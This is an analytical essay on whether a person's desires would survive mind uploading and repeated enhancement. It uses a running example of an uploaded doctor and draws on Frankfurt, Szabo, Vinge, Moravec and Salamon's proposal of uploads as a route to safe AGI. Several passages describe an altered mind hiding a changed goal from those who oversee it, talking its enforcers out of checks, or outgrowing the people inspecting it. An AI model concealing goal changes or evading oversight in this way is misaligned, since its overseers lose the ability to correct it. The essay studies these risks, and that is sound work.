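# Stability of Human Desires Through Mind Uploading and Enhancement

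## Uploading, enhancement and what it means to want something

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain processes in a computer, so that the resulting mind, called an upload or brain emulation, thinks and acts as that person did. Nobody has yet uploaded a human, and the state of the art in 2026 is a fruit fly. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems has run a model of a fly's brain in a simulated body, and the simulated fly walks and grooms but cannot form memories.

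People who hope to upload themselves, or to enhance their minds in other ways, usually want something from it, such as a longer life, time to finish a project, or a say in a world that contains much cleverer minds. Many of their plans assume that the resulting person will still want the same things. Philosophers of uploading have mostly asked other questions. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers writes that the key question from a self-interested point of view is whether he would survive, which he divides into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be him. Even if the answer to both is yes, a doctor who uploads in order to go on curing disease might later lose interest in doing so.

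### Three ways to upload a mind

Chalmers describes three forms of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each attach to a neuron, learn its function and replace it, until no original neurons remain. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the living brain in enough detail to build the model and leaves the brain intact. Chalmers thought no technology then on the horizon could do this. Nondestructive uploading would produce two minds with the same desires, the original person and the upload, which is one reason to treat what an upload wants and who it is as separate questions.

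All three forms aim at emulation, which is more demanding than simulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap written for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. If the brain is treated as a system with state x(t) at time t, the input I and the current state determine the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the state determines the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal update rule also matches f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

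*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. The same problem applies to desires. A model trained on the doctor's diary might write movingly about malaria but lack whatever in her brain motivated her to work on it.

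Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so an upload and its original would soon differ in detail however good the scan. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap therefore requires only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour one would expect from the original under the same noise. This standard is lenient for desires, because the doctor herself might have tired of medicine at fifty with slightly different luck. To count as an emulation of one individual's brain, the emulation must resemble that brain's activity more than any other's and retain most of the person's memories and skills, but the roadmap's criterion doesn't mention desires. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the criteria that concern social roles, subjective experience and personal identity as poorly understood, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave the preservation of personality out of their survey. An engineer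 can reasonably expect desires to be preserved too if the brain's dynamics produce them and the copy is good enough, but no one has tested this.

### Enhancement, intelligence amplification and the Singularity

Enhancement here means using any technical means to raise a person's mental or bodily capacities above what they would otherwise be. Bioethicists usually use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), the standard usage covers biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. On that usage, the same surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. The narrow definition is of little help with uploads, which have no health in the ordinary sense.

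Enhancements range from drugs that sharpen memory or lift mood, through genetic changes that lengthen life and implants that connect the brain to a computer, to changes in an upload's code. A programmer, perhaps the upload itself, could rewrite that code to add a larger working memory, a new sense or a faster way of doing mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs because they work on particular traits rather than whole persons. A longer life may bring prolonged frailty, and greater altruism may weaken the skills a person needs to survive. Increasing altruism is a form of "moral enhancement", which aims to change people's motives. Most enhancements have other aims and would change motives only by accident, if at all.

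Intelligence amplification, the most ambitious kind of enhancement, aims to reach greater-than-human intelligence by improving human minds instead of building new ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described it as an alternative to artificial intelligence and guessed that it was much easier, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He thought a scientist with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His more ambitious examples included direct links between brain and computer, which would help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second, and experiments that would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

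Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to set the pace of change, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reserves the word for an "intelligence explosion", the process that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design better ones still. Vinge's sense is more useful for a study of human desires because it allows that the minds in charge afterwards might once have been people.

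### Copying a mind and altering it

Writers on the subject often discuss copying a mind together with altering it, although copying is meant to leave the mind unchanged. Chalmers, for instance, speaks of scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer, "then enhancing the resulting processes". If the copy is perfect, the doctor's upload will want on its first morning exactly what the doctor wanted the night before, but we can't infer from this what it will want after its tenth upgrade.

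Copying a mind and enhancing one also require different knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that copying takes little understanding of the whole brain. A team would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how those parts produce intelligence. By the same reasoning, it could copy the doctor's devotion to her patients without knowing where in the brain that devotion resides. To improve her memory without changing her devotion, an engineer would need to know which structures serve each, and whether some serve both. So we might well be able to copy minds before we know how to alter them safely.

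Copies and alterations also have to be checked differently. Anyone who suspects a bad copy can compare it with records of the original, and any large difference counts as a fault. An alteration always produces differences, so somebody has to judge which ones the engineer intended.

Running an upload faster could change its desires even if nobody ever edits it. Vinge distinguishes a mind that only runs faster from one that thinks better, and doubts that a very fast dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. Running the doctor's upload a thousand times faster doesn't change its design either. But the upload would live through a thousand years for every calendar year, and people change through what they experience.

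Most long-range plans involve copying a mind once and then altering it many times, so small risks can accumulate into large ones. Suppose each alteration has an independent 99 per cent chance of leaving the doctor's wish to cure disease intact. The wish then has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred alterations. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a mind might notice the damage and repair it, or might take less care with the next alteration after losing some of its concern. Still, anyone whose plan depends on the wish lasting has to explain why the risk would not accumulate in this way.

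### What the doctor wants

The doctor wants many things, and they do not all stand or fall together.

A person's desires for food, sleep and warmth depend on signals from the body as well as on circuits in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones among the factors that may turn out to be necessary for a faithful emulation. Whether an uploaded person ever feels hungry would depend partly on whether the engineers simulate a stomach.

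She also wants a research grant, a quiet laboratory and a better grasp of statistics. These are instrumental goals, which she wants because they serve another goal (early writers on the Singularity called them "subgoals"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that a person forms such a desire by reasoning from something she already wants to something she believes would make it more likely. Instrumental goals ought to change when circumstances do. An upload can stop wanting a laboratory bench and start wanting processor time while still pursuing the same underlying goal.

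Suppose the doctor wants to cure disease for its own sake. Curing disease is then a final goal, which philosophers usually call an "intrinsic desire" and the early Singularity writers called a "supergoal". Real cases are seldom this simple, because a person can want something both for itself and as a means to something else. The father in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for example, wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If half of the doctor's motivation comes from wanting professional esteem, uploading may remove that half and leave the rest intact, and she may not know the proportions until it happens.

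Perhaps she wants to relieve suffering for its own sake, and curing disease is just one way of doing that. The entry calls this kind of desire a "realizer" desire, because curing disease would be an instance of relieving suffering, whereas an instrumental desire aims at a means to the final goal. In that case, an upload that gave up medicine to work on famine would have kept its final goal, though an observer who looked only at its job would conclude that it had changed its mind about what mattered.

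She also has desires about her own desires. She would like to crave cigarettes less, and she wants to go on caring about her patients. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), called these second-order desires and thought them distinctive of human beings. He compares two drug addicts who both want the drug and may both also want to refrain. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to refrain, but he takes the drug every time. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on.

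A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In another of Frankfurt's cases, a physician who treats addicts wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. When a person wants a certain desire to determine what they do, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he considers the capacity for such volitions essential to being a person.

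Uploading could make what a mind wants to want matter far more than it does for humans, whose first-order desires mostly persist whatever they think of them. The unwilling addict struggles against his craving and fails. An upload with access to its own code, and enough understanding of it, could delete the craving quickly, and could delete its concern for patients just as easily.

### Desire, motivation and value

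According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On rival theories, a desire is a disposition to take pleasure in the outcome, or the outcome's seeming good. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, it is the use of a mental representation of the outcome to drive reward-based learning.

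In ordinary people, acting toward a goal, taking pleasure in achieving it and learning from reward mostly occur together, so the choice of theory rarely matters in practice. An upload could have some of these features without the others. For example, it might work on vaccines day and night but feel nothing when they succeed. It would then want to cure disease according to the action theory, but not according to the pleasure theory. An upload whose connections were frozen, so that it could no longer learn from reward, would have no desires on Schroeder's theory, even if it continued to treat patients. Holistic theories, which attribute a desire to a creature when it shows enough of the usual features, would treat both uploads as borderline cases.

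The action theory suits the study of plans best, because plans depend on what people will do, but it has known weaknesses. In Dennis Stampe's counterexample, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and her nerves then make her serve that way. She is disposed to double-fault but does not want to. A faulty upload might have similar tics, so its behaviour would be good evidence of its desires but not proof. Also, a person who uploads partly for the joy of the work would count losing that joy as a loss, whatever she went on doing.

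A desire in this sense can persist while it has no effect. The doctor still wants to cure disease when she is asleep, and a paused upload still wants what it wanted when it was paused. Philosophers call these standing desires, and they are the ones whose stability is in doubt. Motivation covers only which desires move a person at a given moment and how strongly. It varies with mood and tiredness while the underlying desire stays the same. An upload that never got tired might work three times as hard for patients without caring about them any more than before. A value is a final goal that the person also wants to have. The doctor is glad that she wants to cure disease, whereas an unwilling addict wants the drug without valuing it.

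The doctor's case comes down to whether she will still want to cure disease for its own sake after one act of copying and a long series of alterations, and whether her plan requires her to. If she uploaded simply to go on living, the plan has worked even if she takes up astronomy after two centuries. But if a hospital paid for the procedure in return for a thousand years of medical research, that same change means the plan has failed.

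## Which plans depend on desires staying the same

The hospital that paid for a thousand years of medical research was relying on an argument that many plans for uploading and enhancement share:

1. The plan has many stages between the decision to upload and the result.
2. The altered person carries out the later stages.
3. At each stage that person acts on the desires they have then, whatever they wanted at the start.
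4. So the plan reaches its aim only if the later desires still favour it.

The conclusion of this dependence argument is weaker than it looks, because a person can favour an aim without wanting it for its own sake. If the doctor's upload lost all interest in patients but kept working because the hospital paid for its processor time, the hospital would still get its research. But this would last only until the upload found an easier way to earn a living, which might not take a very capable mind long.

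The premises don't hold for every plan. Someone who uploads to escape a fatal illness and then refuses every upgrade is copied once and avoids the risks of editing, though experience will still change her, as it changes everybody.

Someone other than the altered person may also carry out a plan's later stages. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might work with uploads. Technicians save an upload at a chosen moment, start a fresh copy whenever a task comes up, and delete that copy when it finishes. No copy runs long enough to change its mind about anything important. The copies have to accept deletion, and Shulman thinks some people would, since a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. But a fresh copy remembers nothing of the last one's work,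 so for longer jobs Shulman suggests saving a new version after the upload has learned what it needs. Each new version is a slightly changed person, so a thousand years of cumulative research would bring back much of the problem of changing desires.

An earlier self can also try to bind a later one. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives. He would be willing to go down to 95 per cent of his original reluctance and no further. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent, so he minds murder a little less and would be comfortable at 90. If the offers continue, he ends up a murderer. Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi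 to give his most valuable possessions to a friend beforehand, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills.

This works only because the pills don't change Gandhi's attachment to his possessions. An upload that had rewritten several of its desires might not care about losing its possessions, and one that had become much cleverer than its friend might talk the friend out of enforcing the forfeit. So the plan to protect one desire still depends on another, the attachment to possessions, staying the same.

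### Three plans compared

Living longer for one's own sake requires the least stability. The person has to go on wanting to live and stay prudent enough to pay for hardware and keep backups, but their other desires can change. Even losing the wish to live might not count as failure, since many people who want a very long life want it only for as long as they enjoy it.

Others want something more specific. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has reason to want endless life only if they would clearly be the one living it and the life would be suitably related to the aims that now make them want to survive. He doubted that any human life could meet both conditions for ever. Someone whose character stayed fixed would grow bored, like Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who has lived for more than three hundred years. Someone whose character kept changing would end up with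 aims remote from the original ones. An article in defence of immortality on the website Spiral Nature replies that Makropulos is an implausible example because she never matured, and readily accepts that people who live that long will change. This answers the worry about boredom but not the one about remote aims, which matters more to some people than to others. A doctor who wants to live to see the end of malaria needs to keep caring about malaria until it is gone, but a doctor who simply likes being alive could lose interest in malaria and still have what they wanted.

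A plan to become more capable in order to help others requires more stability. The doctor's concern for other people has to survive every enhancement, and stay strong compared with her other desires, until she has given the help. After that, her concern can lapse without harming the plan.

Participants in an internet forum debated whether such concern would last. One expected to want roughly the same things after uploading, and thought that someone who cared about humanity beforehand should still care afterwards. Another replied that the question was what the upload would do, and that altruism might depend on brain circuits for empathy, which could fail in a mind that no longer related to ordinary people. A third said that a faithful upload would still be altruistic in its first minute awake, and that an experience in that minute could change it only if the same experience would have changed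 the original person. Once the upload began to modify its code, the third participant added, some of the guarantees would lapse, though not all. The second participant agreed about the first minute but asked whether the upload would still be altruistic in its 999,999th.

That minute comes a little under two years after the upload wakes, or within seventeen hours of calendar time if it runs a thousand times faster than a brain.

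The claim about the first minute is nearly true by definition, but its exception is large, because waking without a body and finding that one's family seems to move a thousand times more slowly than before might change anyone.

The forum participants also disagreed about what altruism is. One of them had treasured a set of alphabet blocks as a small child but ignored them as an adult, able to picture every interesting arrangement without them. If we care about other people because they interest us, a mind that could predict their every remark might lose interest in the same way. Someone replied that some people want others not to suffer however dull they are, so their concern is a final goal that boredom wouldn't weaken. Nobody had a good answer when asked how a person knows that it is a final goal. Introspection is weak evidence, because someone who has never met a mind that finds all humans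 predictable has never had to separate the two motives.

Several participants trusted copying much more than enhancement. One saw no reason why moving to a computer should change anyone's values, but expected that doubling a person's intelligence overnight would radically change their values within hours. A larger short-term memory might be an exception, if the brain keeps that function separate enough. Another participant was sure that a greatly enhanced mind would not be altruistic toward humanity, because people neither love nor hate individual insects. The reply was that a human who remembered being an insect would probably care more about insects. Both analogies are guesses, and if the new values would be incomprehensible to us, as both sides agreed, we can't know that they would exclude altruism.

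A reader's comment on *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* gives a more general reason to doubt that altruism would survive enhancement: it is far from obvious that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from its other parts.

The third plan is to use uploads as a trustworthy route to greater-than-human intelligence. Anna Salamon makes the case for it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. Salamon expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be dangerous because most possible goals would kill us if a powerful enough mind pursued them. Uploads are better understood because they start with human values, and they could use their speed to work out how to build AGI safely. If the leading project is four years ahead of its rivals and its uploads run a thousand times faster than people, the uploads have four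 thousand years to work on the problem.

The uploads therefore have to keep wanting to build AGI safely, and to refrain from using their power for themselves, for up to four thousand years of their own experience. No human has kept to one purpose for even a twentieth of that. Salamon doesn't regard a world of uploads as stable, since simulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones, so the requirement lasts only until AGI is built or research is halted. Saved copies could also shorten the time any single upload has to stay loyal. Shulman proposes testing a saved version's loyalties exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of its software, before copying it.

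This plan works best if nobody enhances the uploads. Salamon warns that once editing starts, brains can become inhuman fast. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, describes a riskier version, in which an emulation raises its own intelligence by self-modification and then somehow prevents AGI from killing everyone. That version combines the doctor's problem of keeping her concern through many enhancements with much higher stakes. (The essay's own objection is a different one: research that got only part of the way to emulation would mostly help people build AI.)

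Stable desires are also not enough for this plan if the starting desires are bad. A perfectly faithful upload of an ambitious colonel would still have the colonel's ambitions after four thousand years. *3 Uploading*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that uploads would not share the aims of humans, or even of each other, because humans don't share one another's aims.

Even if each individual's desires stay the same, the overall mix of desires in a population can change when some individuals multiply faster than others. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson predicted that fast and cheap copying could once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful force on human values. Suppose one upload in a hundred is happy to copy itself and its line doubles every month, while the rest refuse. After ten months, that line makes up about 91 per cent of the population, even though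 no individual's desires have changed.

### How a desire can fail to last

The motivation may disappear. The doctor's upload would still know that malaria kills children and agree that this is terrible, but it would do nothing. Colleagues would notice quickly. The upload might notice too, and if it still wanted to care about patients, it could ask to be restored from a backup.

When one final goal replaces another, the upload is less likely to ask for help. An uploaded doctor who now cares about astronomy for its own sake, and no longer about medicine, has no reason to want her old goal back. If she expects the hospital to reverse the change, she has a reason to hide it.

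A shift in the balance among desires is harder to spot, because no desire has disappeared. Suppose the upload divides its time in proportion to how strongly it wants things, and wants to cure disease three times as much as it wants to do mathematics. It then spends 75 per cent of its time on curing disease. If an enhancement makes mathematics nine times as attractive, that share falls to 25 per cent, although the upload wants to cure disease as much as before and would truthfully say so. Gandhi's pills cause a similar shift, and he could keep saying that he opposed murder until quite late in the series.

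The same words can also come to mean something else. This nearly happened in the forum exchange, where one participant used "humanity" to mean only unaltered biological humans. On that usage, copying everyone into computers and then killing the originals would destroy humanity. Others thought that the values, thoughts and dreams of the dead would partly survive in the copies, and that "humanity" might cover those too. An upload assigned to protect humanity could drift from the narrow meaning to the wide one over a few centuries. Its stated purpose would still match the original word for word, and it might sincerely deny that anything had changed. This is probably the most dangerous failure for the plan to reach AGI safely, because the whole plan depends on how the uploads interpret their instructions at the end.

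### Constancy and endorsed steps

Few people who hope to live for a thousand years want all their desires to stay constant. They expect to learn and mature a little. They usually want to avoid value drift, a gradual change in final goals that they did not choose and would not have approved beforehand. So they might settle for a weaker condition, that their desires change only in endorsed steps, meaning steps they approved beforehand with adequate understanding.

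Gandhi's case shows that this condition is less safe than it sounds. He knows exactly what each pill does and approves of it when he takes it, but the final result would horrify the man who took the first one. The original Gandhi would count every change after the fifth pill as drift.

If the original person had to approve the whole path in advance, no change could go beyond what she understands now. The doctor can't adequately understand the choices her tenth enhanced successor will face, just as a six-year-old can't give informed approval to a career in tax law.

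Constancy doesn't guarantee endorsement either. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict may never waver, and he would be glad to lose it.

For someone who uploads to go on living, step-by-step approval may well be enough, because each successive self has some say over the next and nobody else is relying on the result. The hospital needs the doctor to keep the one aim it paid for, but the doctor's tastes in music and friends can change. Similarly, anyone who relies on uploads to build AGI safely needs them to keep that aim, but their other desires can change.

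### The arithmetic of many stages

If each stage has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving the aim, as in the doctor's hundred alterations, the probability that the aim survives n stages is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.61 for 50 stages and 0.13 for 200. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the aim through 200 stages, the doctor would need to reduce the risk of losing it at each stage to about 1 in 1,900.

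Restoring from backup makes an upload much more likely to keep its original aim. If someone notices nine in ten failures and returns the upload to the version saved before the stage began, the risk per stage falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The probability that the aim survives 200 stages is then about 0.82.

The stages may also succeed or fail together. Suppose the editing method has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a hidden flaw that destroys the aim on first use, and there is no other risk. The chance of keeping the aim is then 99 in 100, whether the upload goes through one stage or two hundred.

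| How failures arise | 10 stages | 50 stages | 200 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 1 in 100 per stage | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| The same, but someone catches and reverses nine failures in ten | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| One hidden flaw, with a 1 in 100 chance of existing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Strict independence is the least plausible of these assumptions. The same engineers would be using similar methods on the same mind, so their mistakes would tend to recur. They would also learn, and if they halved the risk at every stage, starting from 1 per cent, the chance of keeping the aim would never fall below about 0.98. In Gandhi's case, by contrast, each loss makes the next more likely. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every stage, the chance of keeping the aim through 50 stages is about 0.17.

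It seems reasonable to expect checks to catch nine failures in ten when a motivation has vanished, but optimistic when a word has changed its meaning. The checker's own aims must also stay the same, as they would for an unaltered human or a saved copy, but such a checker will understand less and less of the mind it inspects. If the checks catch nine failures in ten for the first hundred stages and none for the second hundred, the chance of keeping the aim drops from 0.82 to about 0.33.

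The 0.99 figure for a hidden flaw is reassuring only because the assumed chance of a flaw is so small. The first people to edit human minds could easily misunderstand how a brain produces concern for others, and they would probably build the same mistake into their tests, in which case backups would be of little use. If the chance of such a flaw is 0.3, the aim survives with probability 0.7 at most. Early success would be good evidence against a flaw that acts at once, but almost no evidence against one that appears only above a certain level of intelligence.

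All these calculations treat the aim as either kept or lost, but when the balance among desires shifts, the loss is gradual. If each stage leaves the doctor's concern for patients at 99 per cent of its previous strength, only about 13 per cent remains after 200 stages, even though a checker would not call anything that happened along the way a failure.

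## Early writers on human nature: lost drives and minds that outgrow themselves

The risk of losing a desire at any stage depends partly on what sustains it. People felt hunger, lust and rivalry long before anyone wanted to cure malaria, and the newer wish may get its force from the older drives. In the early 1990s, some writers who took uploading and enhancement seriously began to worry about what would happen to those older drives, one fearing that they would be lost in the process and another that they would survive it.

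### Neurons without hormones

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, later known for his work on digital money, belonged to the Extropians, a group who wanted intelligence, lifespan and resources to grow without limit. In *Uploading, Self-Transformation & Sexual Engineering*, Szabo (1993) asked how much of a person a copy of the neurons would capture. He wrote that hormones make most people spend most of their time eating, sleeping and seeking sex. He couldn't tell whether an upload that included the neurons but not the hormones would keep 90 per cent of the person's identity or 10 per cent.

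Szabo named the problem "phantom motivation", after the phantom limbs in which amputees still feel pain. The closest parallel to a phantom limb would be an upload that craves dinner but has no stomach. Szabo worried more about an upload that craves nothing. It would have no reason not to kill itself or hide in an archive until the universe ended, and no reason to buy memory, look for better algorithms or explore the universe. He thought that approving of such projects in the abstract would not be enough, because people have to hunger for them. On the action theory of desire, an upload that merely approved of curing malaria would not want to cure it.

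This argument is about incomplete copying, in which the engineers have left out some of what produced the upload's desires but nobody has edited the desires themselves. The engineers could restore what is missing by simulating the glands, or just by giving the simulated neurons the hormone levels a body would have supplied. Those levels mostly change over minutes or hours, whereas neurons fire in thousandths of a second, so this would probably take far less computing than simulating the brain itself.

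But the engineers might not notice the gap until it was too late. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) had already described a gradual kind of uploading that lets the patient check every step. A robot surgeon scans the brain one thin layer at a time, writes a program to model the layer, and adjusts the program until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly. The patient stays awake and can press a button that switches the program in for the tissue. When she is satisfied that she feels no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and goes deeper. At the end the surgeon disconnects the computer from the empty skull, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one. But her own glands keep working until that moment, so pressing the button could not have shown her what losing them would do to her.

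Even a complete copy might not keep its old pleasures for long, because competition could force it to alter itself. Szabo expected uploads to compete with more experienced uploads, artificial life and evolving trading programs. An upload that spent its processor time on simulated glands, landscapes and old sexual fantasies could go bankrupt, and end up in a museum archive or merged into another mind. To avoid this, it would have to replace hunger, sex and the taste for music with motives that helped it earn a living. If simulating glands takes little processor time, the main loss is the working hours spent at simulated dinners, which a generous employer might allow. Szabo assumed that competition would be fierce and did not try to estimate it.

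His remedy was for people to start changing their desires well before the scan, so that uploading would not bring a sudden break. They would use what he called "fetish engineering" to redirect their sexual interest towards money and information, perhaps by training themselves with aphrodisiacs. They would learn to enjoy good code or a good deal as they now enjoyed music and cooking. He wasn't sure whether a refined taste in music would help with this or get in the way. After uploading, they would hunger and thirst for memory, processor cycles and power. He defended the idea against the charge of perversion by arguing that birth control already defeats the genetic purpose of sex, and that pets and dolls already attract the care that evolved for children.

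The retraining attaches an old drive to a new object. Someone who has learned, with the help of aphrodisiacs, to lust after a bank balance still needs the hormones to feel that lust. If the scan leaves them out, the new desire disappears along with the old one. So the retraining prepares people for competition but does little about phantom motivation.

Szabo also proposed measuring progress by counting the hours per day that a person spends on obsolete biological ends and the hours spent in ways that would benefit an upload. People who spend more time on the second could call themselves transhuman, and those whose schedules it dominates would be posthuman. Suppose the doctor sleeps for eight hours, spends four on meals, family and music, and works on malaria for twelve. Half her day would count as useful to an upload. The measure is easy to apply but a poor guide to what she wants. She might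 gladly give up sleep if she could, and a colleague who works the same twelve hours for fear of being fired would get the same score.

### Growing or repeating

A perfect copy with plenty of money would escape Szabo's worries but still face a dilemma that Vinge described in the same year. He thought a mind that never increased its capacity would come to resemble a tape loop within a few thousand years, so a mind would have to grow to live for ever. But he asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the soul it had started as. An upload that keeps enhancing itself risks losing interest in what it used to be.

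The figure of a few thousand years is a guess about how much a human character contains. A mind with a finite number of states must eventually repeat one, though not necessarily soon. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and a machine that went through a trillion of them every second would cover only about 3 × 10²⁸ in a billion years. In 1998 Vinge allowed a little more time, saying he could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand.

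Vinge explained the other half of the dilemma to Kevin Kelly in the interview *Singular Visionary*. Asked about his dream in life, he said that he wanted to be a lot smarter and live for ever, then described a problem with this wish. A creature a billion times greater than he was would resemble him about as much as he resembled his own zygote, and this was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly said that it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said that it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye still turns the water in a bathtub blue, and a trace of colour remains when the bath is emptied into a swimming pool millions of years later. Towards the end of time, the dye is as diluted as if the thimble had been emptied into the Atlantic.

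None of the dye in this story disappears, so the story illustrates loss through a shift in the balance among desires, as when a million newer desires far outweigh the doctor's wish to cure malaria. But unlike dye, a desire can also direct the other parts of a mind, much as the goal of curing malaria may still direct a charity that has grown from three employees to three thousand.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected about a dozen commentaries on Vinge's essay, and Vinge came close to this idea in his reply to Hanson's own. He described a possible superhuman whose conscious, deciding part is hardly deeper than a human being, but which has extraordinarily good intuition because of the vast processing underneath. He was discussing whether humans could understand such a creature, and he did not apply the idea to desires. If it is workable, though, the doctor could grow without losing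 her aims, because they would stay in the part that decides while the growth happened elsewhere. The two parts would have to be more separate than they are in people, whose intuitions affect what they find worth wanting.

The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick was amazed that people denounce the prospect of endless, constantly revised lives, and Vinge sided with him. Vinge wrote that to live for a million or a billion years he would have to become something much greater, and he didn't object to that. But he thought this made the goal "not quite what it might have seemed in the past". A person who wants to live for ever so that she can see malaria gone may change so much along the way that she no longer cares about malaria.

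Perry (2004), a later writer on immortality, also rejects a life that repeats a limited stock of mental states. Perry looks instead to endless personal growth, in which the person keeps changing, "though not arbitrarily", and could go on recalling a growing body of past experiences. This would help with fellow-feeling, since the later mind would at least know what the earlier one had cared about. But people often remember desires they no longer have, as adults remember wanting childhood toys.

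### Fang and talon

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer route to the Singularity than artificial intelligence, but was disappointed. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that millions of years of evolution had inclined humans to treat competition as deadly. He added that much of this deadliness may no longer be necessary, since losers today often adopt the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

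Here the danger comes from desires remaining stable. A faithful copy would inherit the rivalry, and enhancement would make the copy better at acting on it. Szabo feared that evolved drives would vanish, while Vinge feared that they would persist, and both could be right about different drives. Hunger relies heavily on signals from the body, whereas suspicion of rivals may depend mostly on neurons, which the scan records. If engineers left out the hormones, the upload might stop feeling hunger but still be suspicious of rivals.

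A mind built from scratch would not inherit human drives, including the ones people are glad to have. It would lack pity and parental affection unless its builders knew how to supply them. Salamon's case for uploads as a route to AGI rests on the opposite fear, that a mind built from scratch would lack human motives. Vinge offered his suggestion only as a possibility and gave no reason to think that a mind without human motives would usually be kind.

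Vinge did mention one reason for kindness that doesn't depend on evolved sympathy. He credited I. J. Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but could not find the source. An enhanced doctor who expected to meet still greater minds would want them to follow the rule, but it is less obvious what she would gain by following it herself, because those minds might not care how she treated anyone. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to state. His slightly changed version, published as *Technological Singularity* in *Whole Earth Review* (Vinge, 1993), omits the rule.

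By 1996 Vinge had found gentler models of competition, which he described in a short essay attached to his 1998 replies. Bacteria pass genes between very different types, so the losers in a contest often contribute to later solutions. Companies also compete, but few people die as a result, and a failed company's knowledge can be used elsewhere. Vinge imagined a network of minds that merge, divide and exchange parts in the same way. Minds could then lose without dying, and no one would have to remove rivalry from human nature. Such a network would also undermine what he called the notion of a persistent self. The doctor's wish to cure malaria might survive there as a bankrupt company's patents do, if another mind found a use for it.

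### Steering one's own change

A more hopeful view was that people who could redesign themselves would keep their values, because they would be choosing the changes. Moravec sometimes sounds as if he held this view, as when he writes at the end of *Mind Children* (1988) that humans can choose goals and "steadfastly pursue them", accepting short-term losses for later benefits. But that passage is about how humanity might guide a previously blind evolution, and it is no evidence that an upload would keep its particular aims. Elsewhere in the book he says that a mind that hopes to be immortal must be ready to adapt constantly from within.

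*After Life*, which Moravec adapted from the book, describes what this might involve. After the copying, the upload speeds itself up a thousandfold and has hours to consider what to do about a falling cup. It soon gets bored, so one of its first edits is to delay boredom, which lets it work on long problems with many sidetracks. It also needs a larger short-term memory for longer trains of thought, and a larger long-term memory because it lives through nearly a century every month.

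Each alteration creates the reason for the next, and Moravec says that the new abilities will "dictate" changes of personality. But reducing boredom could make some desires more stable. An upload that hardly ever got bored might keep working on malaria for a thousand years, as the hospital would want. It might also spend all that time on a hopeless vaccine, because boredom is part of what makes people give up on a bad idea.

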